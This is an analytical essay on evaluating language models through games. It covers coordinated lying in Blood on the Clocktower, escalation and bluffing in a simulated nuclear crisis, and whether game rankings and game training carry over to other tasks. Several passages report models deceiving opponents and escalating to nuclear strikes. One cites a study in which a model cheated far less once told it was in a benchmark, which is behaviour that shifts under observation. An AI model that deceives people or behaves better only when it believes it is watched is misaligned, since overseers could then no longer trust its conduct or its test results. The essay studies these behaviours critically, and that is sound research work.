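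A model's dispositions can affect its results even when lying isn't the main skill. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) describes a survival game in which eleven models fought each other over 30 matches. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of them, compared with 9% for each model in an even contest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling the others where it was. Liang argues that most people would prefer Sonnet's behaviour where they are about to use these models. But the result doesn't show whether Sonnet misjudged the game or put cooperation ahead of winning.

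### Lying as a team

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tested models on Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Werewolf. The evil players know each other from the start, and one of them is the Demon. The good players know only their own roles, many of which have special powers. Everyone votes each day on whom to execute, and the Demon secretly kills someone each night. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins by killing off the good players. The rules can give players false information, so a contradiction doesn't prove that somebody lied.

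Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, used 386 games to rank the models. Copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. This makes it clear which model was responsible for a win, but copies of the same model may follow each other's plans more easily than a mixed team would.

GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. That lead corresponds to winning about 92% of games between the two. Blanco (2026) adds in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* that Astra was 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March. Patel credits the year's progress to better coordination, strategic reasoning and coherence over long games.

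According to Blanco, OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic comes from games where its models play good, because they are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. The two companies' models are almost level when they play evil. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model lies best. The results by side also give little support to the idea that Anthropic's models lost because they were reluctant to lie, since that reluctance should have shown up mainly when they played evil.

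Patel's transcripts show models planning lies together. In one game, the Demon, played by Astra, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. An evil teammate whose power would outlast its death privately called itself "expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse it of being evil. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate, and another player's power then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

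In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Opus 4.6 played the good team. The village had correctly identified the Demon, but another evil player would inherit his role when he died. She joined the calls to execute him and proposed that, if the game continued afterwards, the village should next execute the player claiming to be the Saint. The claim was true, and evil wins immediately if the Saint is executed. The Saint agreed to the deal, and the Demon used his last words to support it.

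Models that play like this are clearly willing to deceive when a game gives them an evil role. But Patel picked these games because the plays were impressive, so they show what the models can do, not how often they do it. He also reports that the games expose limits in current models' long-term planning and reasoning. Neither example contradicts this, because the first relied on one early sacrifice, after which the Demon had little left to do, and the second required planning only a day ahead.

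A separate leaderboard, Clocktower Radio, has each pair of models play mirrored games and reports their win rates on each side:

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% | 26 |

MiMo and Kimi have almost equal ratings, but MiMo's results depend much more on its role. MiMo may be less able or less willing to deceive than Kimi. However, with so few matches, the 16-point difference between their win rates when playing evil roles could easily be due to chance.

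### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy poses the same problem over a longer game. Players negotiate in private but can't enforce their agreements. They reveal their moves simultaneously, so a player can promise support and attack instead, and a well-timed betrayal may decide the game.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, cites the 2022 work on CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, as evidence of both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive. In 2021, another program reached superhuman level in a version of Diplomacy without communication. Both systems were specialised, so their results provide little evidence about whether a general-purpose model would break a promise.

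The version without communication is still a useful control. If a model plays it well but does badly once players can talk, its tactics are sound and its negotiation is weak. To find out whether the model is unable or unwilling to betray its allies, researchers could run the full game with two prompts, one calling broken promises a normal part of play and the other asking the model to keep its word, and count betrayals as well as wins. If the first prompt produces more betrayals but no more wins, the model was willing to break promises but did so at poor moments.

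### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne's own experiment, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), concerns escalation as well as deception. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all now well behind the frontier, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action and then chose a public signal and a private action. Neither could see the other's choice for that turn. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, while Payne used a numerical scale to analyse them: 125 and above for nuclear posturing, 450 for tactical nuclear strikes, 850 for threats of strategic strikes and 1,000 for full strategic war. Occasionally,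 a simulated accident replaced an action with a more severe one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident.

Comparing the signal with the action shows whether a model did what it had announced. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals 72–75% of the time, and Gemini's did 50% of the time. Claude was most reliable when little was at stake, when 84% of its actions matched its signals. It went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones.

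The design of Payne's game encourages deception. On every turn, each model chooses a public signal and a private action, which may differ. The models also judge each other's credibility. Payne writes that they "spontaneously attempt deception", but the result shows only that they will use an opportunity to bluff, not that they would look for one.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level, and its wins against the other models:

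| Model | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Strategic war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The most widely reported figure, 95%, is the share of games in Payne's paper in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, a category that starts with alerts and posturing. Reports described it differently: King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* says that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) says that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of them. The rates of tactical use in the table are lower, but still very high by historical standards.

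Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and the models chose none of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2 best illustrates why ability and willingness need separate tests. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every match against another model. Its predictions in those games were nearly as accurate as Claude's, with an average error of 97 points compared with 85, although it tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be. With a deadline, it escalated and won most of its games. Someone who saw only the games without a deadline might have concluded that it couldn't play ruthlessly.

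The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is better established than the change in its results. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about 0.3% of the time, and a change as large as the one in its win record about 6% of the time. But no scenario was played both with and without a deadline, so the scenario changed along with the time limit. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

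The evidence about all-out war is much weaker. In the main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars to the accident rule, which raised its chosen actions of 725 and 950 to 1,000, but in several footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic war. This discrepancy affects one of his main examples of deception, in which GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then struck. GPT-5.2 signalled 725 on the final turn. If it also chose 725, the signal was honest and its opponent erred by ignoring it.

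Payne also describes Claude as having a firm limit because it never started a strategic war. That may be right, but zero cases in 14 games is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. Gemini deliberately started one such war in its 14 games, and a difference of one war is too small to show that the two models have different limits.

### Where the escalation comes from

Payne suggests two reasons why no model conceded. Training may have made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or the models may have reasoned that any concession would ruin their reputation. In September 2026, an article in War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and foreign policy, argued that the source of this kind of escalation is unknown and that researchers need experiments to isolate it.

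Payne's design leaves several other explanations open. One of the two states has a leader with a risk-tolerant style, so a model that escalates in that role may be following its assigned role. Every game also has a winner, and a model trying to win has little reason to offer concessions that only bring defeat closer. The models may also be imitating books and films about nuclear crises, in which leaders rarely back down early.

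Researchers could test each explanation by changing the game. They could give both leaders the same cautious character, score a nuclear exchange as a loss for both sides, or run every scenario with and without a deadline. With seven scenarios and three pairs of models, the deadline comparison would take 42 games, twice as many as Payne ran, and repeating each game several times would be better still.

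A comparison with humans would also help. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This supports the concern about escalation, but the models were also highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed, which is a reason to test several framings before attributing the behaviour to a model's character.

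### Checks that separate ability from willingness

Five checks can help, and some of these studies used versions of them:

- Changed instructions show whether a model can do something that it normally avoids. If it bluffs well after a prompt says that bluffing is allowed, the ability was there all along. Payne's deadlines worked somewhat like this, although the scenarios changed too.
- Relabelled actions keep the same consequences but remove loaded words. Payne hid the numbers on the escalation ladder and left the descriptions, so the models still knew when they were choosing a nuclear strike. Calling the same action "option 17" and describing only its effects on the score would show how much the word "nuclear" matters.
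- Swapped roles compare a model's play when it has to lie with its play when it has to catch liars. Clocktower Radio does this with mirrored games. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gives seven models separate Werewolf ratings as wolf and villager, whereas Game Arena's Werewolf ranking combines the roles.
- A neutral version keeps the strategic problem but drops the story. Payne comes closest with an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Gemini was ruthless and OpenAI's models were highly cooperative. Payne sees strong parallels with the nuclear games, but those are a different game with newer models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the story.
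- Signs that a model treats the scene as a test can explain why it behaves better or worse than it would elsewhere. Researchers can look for such signs in its written reasoning, or tell it that it is being tested and see what changes.

An experiment outside games shows how large the last effect can be. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 evidently could cheat in both conditions, so the lower rate reflects its willingness to cheat when told about the benchmark.

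Games may have the opposite effect, because a model that knows it is playing may lie or escalate more freely than it would in real work. A model could therefore look dangerous in a nuclear simulation and honest in a behaviour test, even if neither result shows how it acts when it believes the consequences are real.

The companies that make the models also have less reason to publicise these scores than scores in games such as chess, because they may not want to advertise that a model lies well. Independent testers can supply some of the missing results, as Patel did at a cost of about $20,000. Companies also have good reason to train models to lie less, which could lower their scores in these games without removing the ability to deceive. A falling score would then be weak evidence that a model couldn't deceive people if instructed to.

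## Do game rankings predict results elsewhere?

A model may do well in an unfamiliar game, without exploiting any loophole, and still be unremarkable at everything else. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how well game rankings predict performance elsewhere. *GENSTRAT* ranked models on generated betting games and found much the same ranking in other kinds of game, including a board game and a contract negotiation. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) found that performance in Pokémon battles was "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to performance on standard benchmarks.

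However, one study compared games with other games, all run by the same software. The other compared a game with tests of subjects such as mathematics and coding, using scores that many organisations had reported.

### Betting games made by a program

GENSTRAT's generator produces two-player card games with hidden cards, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Kuhn poker is among the simplest games of this kind. For each game, the generator chooses a deck, hand sizes and a sequence of phases, such as betting, auctions and peeking at cards, and conditions that determine which phases occur. It then plays the game 2,000 times with random moves and discards it if, for instance, one seat wins more than 65% of the decided deals. The generator kept 2,000 of the 12,351 games it tried.

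One of these games uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, puts three into the pot and receives three cards. After a first round of betting, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of losing a chip. Both then draw another card, and whoever has more chips secretly gets an extra peek before the second round of betting. Later phases may let the players swap cards. If nobody folds, the hand with the higher total wins, but a pair of jacks adds three points and each king subtracts three. Each player therefore bets on a hand that will change, against an opponent who may have seen part of it.

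The researchers measured every game in five ways, using simulated play without any language models:

- **State space** is the number of different situations a player could face.
- **Temporal contingency** is how much the choice between actions now depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds.
- **Opponent dependence** is how much that choice depends on who the opponent is.
- **Information** is how much a player gains by planning around its own cards.
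- **Precision** is the cost of a slightly wrong choice, such as betting one chip too many.

They then picked 50 games that differed as much as possible on an earlier version of these measures. Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, which came to 40,412 matches. A match is a single deal, and the models have no record of earlier matches, so they can't learn an opponent's habits.

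The rating works like Bradley-Terry but uses chips instead of wins. For a match between models $i$ and $j$,

$$y=\alpha_i-\alpha_j+\varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the number of chips $i$ gained minus the number $j$ gained, $\alpha$ is a model's strength in chips per game, and $\varepsilon$ is luck. GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B last at −2.56. The predicted margin between them is 3.28, so Astra would take about 1.6 chips from Llama in an average deal.

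First place is uncertain because Astra's interval, 0.52 to 0.94, includes the scores of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are all 0.63 or 0.64. The ranking also depends on counting chips rather than wins. A rating based on wins had a rank correlation of only 0.77 with the published one.

### How much the games have in common

If each game required a different skill, a model's strength in one game would not predict its strength in another. After the researchers corrected for noise, differences between models that held across all the games accounted for about three times as much variance as differences specific to particular games. Much of that gap comes from Llama's very low scores. Without Llama, the ratio falls to about 1.5, and the uncertainty is large enough that the game-specific differences could account for more of the variance.

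The study also found a single common factor that explains 38% of the variation left after subtracting each model's average strength, so the figure isn't the share of performance due to general strategic ability. The factor reflects that some games, mostly those with high temporal contingency, separate strong models from weak ones more than others do. The best and worst models were 1.8 chips apart in the third of games with the least temporal contingency and 5.0 chips apart in the third with the most.

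The games may all partly test reading ability, including how well a model follows long instructions, which is useful but distinct from strategic reasoning. The rulebooks run from about 8,600 characters to almost 39,000, and games with more possible situations tend to have longer rulebooks. When the researchers adjusted for rulebook length, Llama's disadvantage in those games shrank by more than half.

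### Play against a perfect opponent

The researchers computed perfect play for 27 of the 50 games as an outside standard. Perfect play here means an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. No player can expect to do better than break even against it over an equal number of deals in each seat.

Ten models played 1,080 matches against these strategies. The five frontier models broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal (interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28). The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. The researchers also checked 66,306 decisions from the tournament, and 99.1% of Astra's gave up nothing against perfect play.

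The solved games are mostly the easier ones. The researchers could check decisions in only two of the 16 hardest games, so there is no perfect standard for most of the games that best separate the models.

A player can also break even against an equilibrium strategy without playing one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will break even against an opponent who chooses at random, but will lose to anyone who notices the habit. The models had similar habits. When the researchers asked Astra the same question ten times at points where perfect play requires mixing actions at random, it changed its answer at only 9% of them. An opponent who knew its habits at these points could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal, so this weakness matters little in the solved games.

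Good play can lower a model's rating. In one three-card game, the equilibrium strategy sometimes bluffs with a jack. Astra bluffed this way against Llama, which called every time, and lost six chips per bluff. Astra's strength in that game was −0.95, although it ranked first overall.

### From betting games to other games

The researchers tested whether the ranking would hold in games no model had played before. They first generated ten betting games and fixed their predictions in advance. The predicted and actual strengths had a rank correlation of 0.96. In ten generated card games without betting, where players draft cards and collect sets, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83.

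They then built six games outside the betting generator: three card games, a board game with hidden territory, a market in which two firms compete repeatedly, and a negotiation over four issues. The rankings from individual games agreed with the original ranking at between 0.66 and 0.88, and the average over all six agreed at 0.95. Averaging reduces noise, so we would expect the average to agree more closely if the games share an underlying skill.

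Individual models still did better in some games than in others. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth of ten in the three card games. In the negotiation, the ranking predicted a model's own earnings fairly well (0.82), but was worse at predicting the total value of a deal to both sides (0.54).

Perhaps the same models do well everywhere because they are better at everything. The researchers tested this by holding fixed each model's score on LMArena. The method is a partial correlation:

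$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is strength in the betting games, $y$ is strength in the six new games and $z$ is the LMArena score. $x$ and $y$ correlate at 0.95, and each correlates with $z$ at about 0.72. The formula gives 0.90, so the correlation between the two sets of games hardly depends on what LMArena measures.

The result is striking, but it comes from only ten models, and the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. It is also sensitive to small changes. If the correlation between the two sets of games were 0.80 instead of 0.95, the partial correlation would drop to about 0.58. The test the researchers planned in advance used only three of the six games and gave 0.98, with a narrower interval of 0.76 to 1.00. They added the six-game version afterwards.

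LMArena is also a weak control. It records which answers people prefer in conversation, so models with the same score can still differ considerably in general reasoning. Controlling for mathematics and coding scores would be a stricter test. GENSTRAT's ranking predicts results across a varied set of new games, but they all ran on the same engine as the betting games and had similar rulebooks, so a model that handles this format well has an advantage in all of them. On Game Arena, by contrast, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first in chess and last in Dots and Boxes.

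### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues organised a two-track competition in the second half of 2025. In the battling track, two players each bring a team of six Pokémon and choose their moves at the same time. Each can see only part of the other's team at first, and luck affects the outcome of many moves. A battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns. The comparison with other benchmarks uses an estimate of a player's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

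In the speedrunning track, agents play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the agent thinks, so slow reasoning lengthens the run even when it leads to good decisions. One team needed 649 actions, compared with the winner's 1,608, but finished fifth because it took over two hours.

Specialised systems beat language models in both tracks. The leading battlers all used search or reinforcement learning, which trains a program through trial and error, and the organisers' best trained programs could compete with top human players. These were the main speedrunning times:

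| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Winning team | 40 minutes 13 seconds |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Fastest entry that relied on a language model throughout | 1 hour 29 minutes |

The winning team used a language model only to divide up the route and write a first set of scripts. It then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks through reinforcement learning. Without a harness, the frontier models of 2025 made effectively no progress. The time limit caused part of the gap in battles, because language-model agents that ran short of time fell back on simpler methods or forfeited. The organisers later added a ranking with much longer time limits.

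A high Pokémon rating doesn't by itself predict ability at other tasks. Training for battles was the best way to win them, and a program trained that way can't do mathematics at all, however high its rating. Google points out that nobody built language models for any particular game, which makes their ratings better evidence of wider ability, but this would no longer be true if labs began training models on Pokémon.

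### How unrelated is "nearly orthogonal"?

Karten and colleagues' comparison used a table of public scores for 83 models on 49 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled the table and later expanded it to 84 models and 133 benchmarks in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026). They found that two numbers per model are enough to predict most of its scores fairly well. The first is close to a measure of general capability, and models that rank high on it tend to do better on nearly every benchmark. The second separates types of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

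Battling fitted this pattern badly. Two such numbers explained 91% of the variance in the ordinary benchmarks but only 27% in battle scores. Rank correlations between battle scores and the 49 benchmarks averaged 0.45 in absolute value, and the highest was 0.77. Karten and colleagues concluded that Pokémon measures abilities that existing tests miss, such as reasoning with hidden information against an opponent.

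Some direct evidence supports this. After a small mistake, weaker models made worse ones and lost battles they could still have won. The paper calls this "panic behavior," and a test made of separate questions can't reveal it.

But a correlation of 0.77 is not nearly orthogonal by any ordinary standard. It is about the same as the one between GENSTRAT's ranking and LMArena:

| Comparison | Models | Rank correlation |
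|---|---|---|
| GENSTRAT's 50 games and ten fresh betting games | 10 | 0.96 |
| GENSTRAT's 50 games and six other games | 10 | 0.95 |
| GENSTRAT's 50 games and LMArena | 11 | 0.75 |
| Pokémon battling and the most closely related of 49 benchmarks | at most 16 | 0.77 |
| Pokémon battling and the 49 benchmarks on average | at most 16 | 0.45 (ignoring signs) |

The correlation of 0.77 is probably too high, because it is the highest of 49 and therefore partly luck. Comparing 91% with 27% is also unfair, because the 91% describes how well the two numbers fit the benchmarks used to calculate them, and they would fit almost any new test less well. A fairer comparison would leave out one ordinary benchmark at a time and measure how much of its variance the others explain.

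### Why a low correlation is ambiguous

Even if battling had correlated weakly with everything, that wouldn't have shown that it measures something different. Noise alone lowers a correlation. With reliability expressed as the correlation between two runs of the same test,

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose the abilities measured by a game and a coding test correlate at 0.8. If the game has a reliability of 0.5 and the coding test 0.9, the observed correlation will be $0.8\times\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 0.54. The observed correlation is lower mainly because the models played too few games, but someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the two tests measure rather different things.

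This may have happened with some of the Pokémon scores. Karten and colleagues list each model's total cost and cost per battle. Dividing the first by the second gives about 11 battles for MiniMax M2.5, 18 for Kimi K2.5 and more than 200 for Claude Opus 4.6. After 11 battles, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

The number of models matters as well as the number of games. Only 16 of the models with battle scores appeared in the benchmark table. With that many, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.77. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) reports that only 33.8% of the table's cells contain a score, so many individual correlations probably rest on even fewer models. If the 16 models are typical of the table, the average benchmark has scores for five or six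 of them. With six models, the interval for 0.45 runs from −0.57 to 0.92.

Small samples can also make tests look more closely related than they are. Ignoring the signs makes negative chance correlations positive, so they no longer cancel out the positive ones. For unrelated tests, the average size would be about 0.21 with 16 models and 0.37 with six. The average of 0.45 could therefore understate a much stronger relationship, or a good part of it could be due to chance.

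Correlations can also be low because the models tested are close in ability. Height is a great advantage in basketball, but it predicts performance much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If two tests correlate at 0.8 across all models, they correlate at about 0.55 across a group with half the spread of ability. GENSTRAT's ranking correlates with LMArena's at 0.75 across eleven models, but at −0.37 among the top six, whose strengths are too close to order reliably.

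The Pokémon harness further narrowed the differences between models. Without it, Gemini 3 Flash had an estimated 71% chance of beating a random opponent, and the tiny Gemma 3 1B had a 29% chance. With the harness, which can search several moves ahead, Gemma reached 53%. The results therefore depend less on the models' own abilities when the harness is used.

The models may also have run with different settings in the battles than on other benchmarks. In battles, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an average of 54 tokens per turn, Qwen3.5 Plus eight, and GPT-5.2 about 4,270. Zeng and Papailiopoulos generally used the settings that developers emphasise, which often allow a lot of reasoning. A model that solves hard mathematics problems after writing thousands of tokens may well play badly when it writes only eight per turn.

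Some of these problems are easy to fix. Researchers could have the models play two separate sets of battles to measure reliability, run the same models with the same settings on a dozen other benchmarks, and correct the correlations for noise. If the corrected correlations were still low, battles would measure something that the other benchmarks don't.

Being unrelated to other benchmarks wouldn't by itself make a game rating useful, because random numbers would be unrelated to them too. The part of a Pokémon score that other tests can't predict might reflect strategic ability, knowledge of Pokémon, or a good fit with the harness. To find out, researchers have to test whether that part predicts results outside the game.

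### From games to work

There is very little evidence on whether game rankings predict how well a model does a job. Most comparisons so far, including Hu et al.'s comparison of eight models, relate games to other benchmarks. None of the studies here shows such a link for ratings in chess, poker or Pokémon.

The closest test of business strategy, *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026), also uses a simulation. It had 34 models play Back Bay Battery, an exercise widely used in business schools, in which the player runs a battery company for eight simulated years. An established product brings in 80% of revenue at the start, but its sales fall around the fourth year. A newer technology could replace it, but only after several years of investment that may not pay off. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two. Large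 forecasting errors or repeated losses get the player fired.

Teaching materials for the Back Bay Battery exercise are online, so the researchers renamed the company, products and customers, and rewrote the background text. In a check with six models, four could explain how to win when the question used the exercise's original name, and none could when it used the new name.

The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. Models improved steadily until early 2025, and the best of them, o3-mini, beat the average of 249 MBA students. Scores then fell, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and later models such as Claude Opus 4.5 were below the students' average. Up to o4-mini, models that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, tended to run the company better, but this relationship reversed among the newest models.

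Allen and McDonald's data show that the newer models made good profits from the established product but invested too little in its replacement. They see the results as a sign that progress on general benchmarks no longer guarantees progress in strategy, which is a broader conclusion than the data support. The instructions didn't say which goal mattered most, and two of the three parts of the score reward growth, so a model that took profit as its goal would score badly even if it pursued that goal well.

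The researchers tested this by telling the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still fell short of the best earlier results, so a misunderstood goal wasn't their only problem. But o3-mini did much worse, because it overspent on the new technology and got fired. One added instruction removed the older models' advantage, so the original ranking is an unreliable guide to which model is the better strategist.

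The comparison with people is also loose. The students played unsupervised, and their course covered this kind of dilemma, so they probably expected it. All the models are at least about a year old. Because Allen and McDonald compared the simulation with GPQA and LMArena, it is still unclear whether chess or poker ratings would have predicted the results any better.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to real work, although it doesn't involve games. The researchers generated a separate test for each of many occupations and compared the results with those on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks based on professional work. The average rank correlation was 0.67. In most cases, the occupation tests predicted GDPval results at least as well as ordinary benchmarks did. GDPval consists of sample tasks, so the correlation doesn't show how a model would perform over months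 in a job.

The same design would work for games. Researchers could rate a set of models on several games, collect their scores on GDPval or a similar test, and check whether adding the game ratings improves a prediction based on general benchmarks alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4, they would need nearly 50 models, about three times as many as in the Pokémon comparison. That would be affordable with short card games, but with Civilization V, the games alone would cost between $50,000 and $155,000 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices.

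## Does training on games improve other tasks?

A game score can predict other abilities even if practising the game improves none of them. A vocabulary test, for example, is a fair guide to how much someone has read, but memorising the words on the test would raise the score without making anyone better read. GENSTRAT's ranking predicted results in other kinds of game, but that doesn't show that training a model on betting games would make it a better negotiator.

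This matters because AI companies choose what to train their models on. If training on a game raises only the game score, the score becomes a worse guide to everything else once companies start training for it. As a simple illustration, suppose a model's game score is the sum of its general ability $A$ and an unrelated skill $S$ that is useful only in that game. Across many models, the correlation between the game score and general ability is

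$$r=\frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_S^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If general ability varies by 10 points and game-specific skill by 5, the correlation is 0.89. If some companies then train heavily on the game and others don't, the spread in game-specific skill might grow to 20 points, and the correlation would fall to 0.45.

*Game2Real-Bench* (2026) found a strong correlation between scores on toy games and scores on real-world visual tasks across 25 models that accept images, but little transfer from the games to the tasks. Putting a worked example from a game in the prompt improved only some abilities. Several models got better at reasoning about constraints, while their perception of fine detail consistently got worse. An example in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than training, which changes the model itself.

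### Self-play and mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game, then tested them mainly on mathematics. Each model trained by self-play, taking both sides of a game, and wrote out its reasoning before each move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Training made the winner's replies more likely and the loser's less likely. Because the model played both sides, its opponent improved along with it.

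Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so the method subtracts the average result for that game and seat from each player's result. If the first player averages 0.3, a win in that seat counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

Each model trained for 400 updates with 128 samples per update, about 51,000 samples in all. For comparison, other copies of the models learned to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics:

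| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Every model improved with self-play, but the three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points and the other two gained only 1.4 and 2.0. A base model has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in answering questions. Much of the base models' gain may come from learning to set out a complete answer, which the other models could already do.

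The game records fit this explanation. At the start of training, games lasted an average of 1.69 moves, and the model wrote about 4,060 tokens of reasoning per move. By the end, games lasted 9.55 moves and the model wrote half as much per move. Winning tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, so many of the early games probably ended in invalid replies. The longer games at the end suggest that the model had learned to give fewer invalid replies, though it may have learned other things too.

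Tidier replies can't be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues also trained the 4B model on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, so it must have learned to give valid replies. But its benchmark average ended at 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's, while self-play on the same game raised the average to 43.4.

Liu and colleagues think the models learned general ways of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions, and found that late in training the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They call this near-perfect transfer. But the similar rates don't show that playing poker caused the model to reason this way in mathematics, where splitting a problem into cases is common anyway and a model trained only on mathematics might do it just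 as often.

Training the 4B model directly on mathematics problems raised its average to 46.0, compared with 44.5 for training on games. The result for games is strong given that they contain no mathematics problems, but the paper doesn't say whether the two kinds of training used the same amount of computing. Training on mathematics and then on games did best, at about 48. To show that the games helped more than extra mathematics training would, the researchers would also have to test a model that spent the additional time on mathematics.

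A later study got mixed results from the same method. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran the official SPIRAL code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, the trained model scored 45% and the untrained one 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The two-problem drop is weak evidence that training did harm, but the later study clearly did not reproduce the earlier 19-point gain. It did reproduce the gain on Minerva, another mathematics test, where the score rose from about 24% to 42%.

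In Feng and colleagues' own method, the reward also depends on GPT-4's judgment of how abstract the model's reasoning is and whether it develops during the game. A win reached by listing cases and calculating expected values therefore earns a higher reward than one reached with a rule of thumb about kings and queens. The resulting model scored 60% on AMC-23. But the study didn't test whether rewarding the same style of reasoning in text unrelated to games would work as well, so we can't tell how much the games contributed.

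Puzzles without an opponent may also help with mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7B model whose later training consisted entirely of logic puzzles, first through imitation and then through reinforcement learning. On a hard mathematics test, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Competition between players is therefore probably not essential for improvement, although this measure doesn't show how often the model is right on a single attempt.

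### Games compared with mathematics and code

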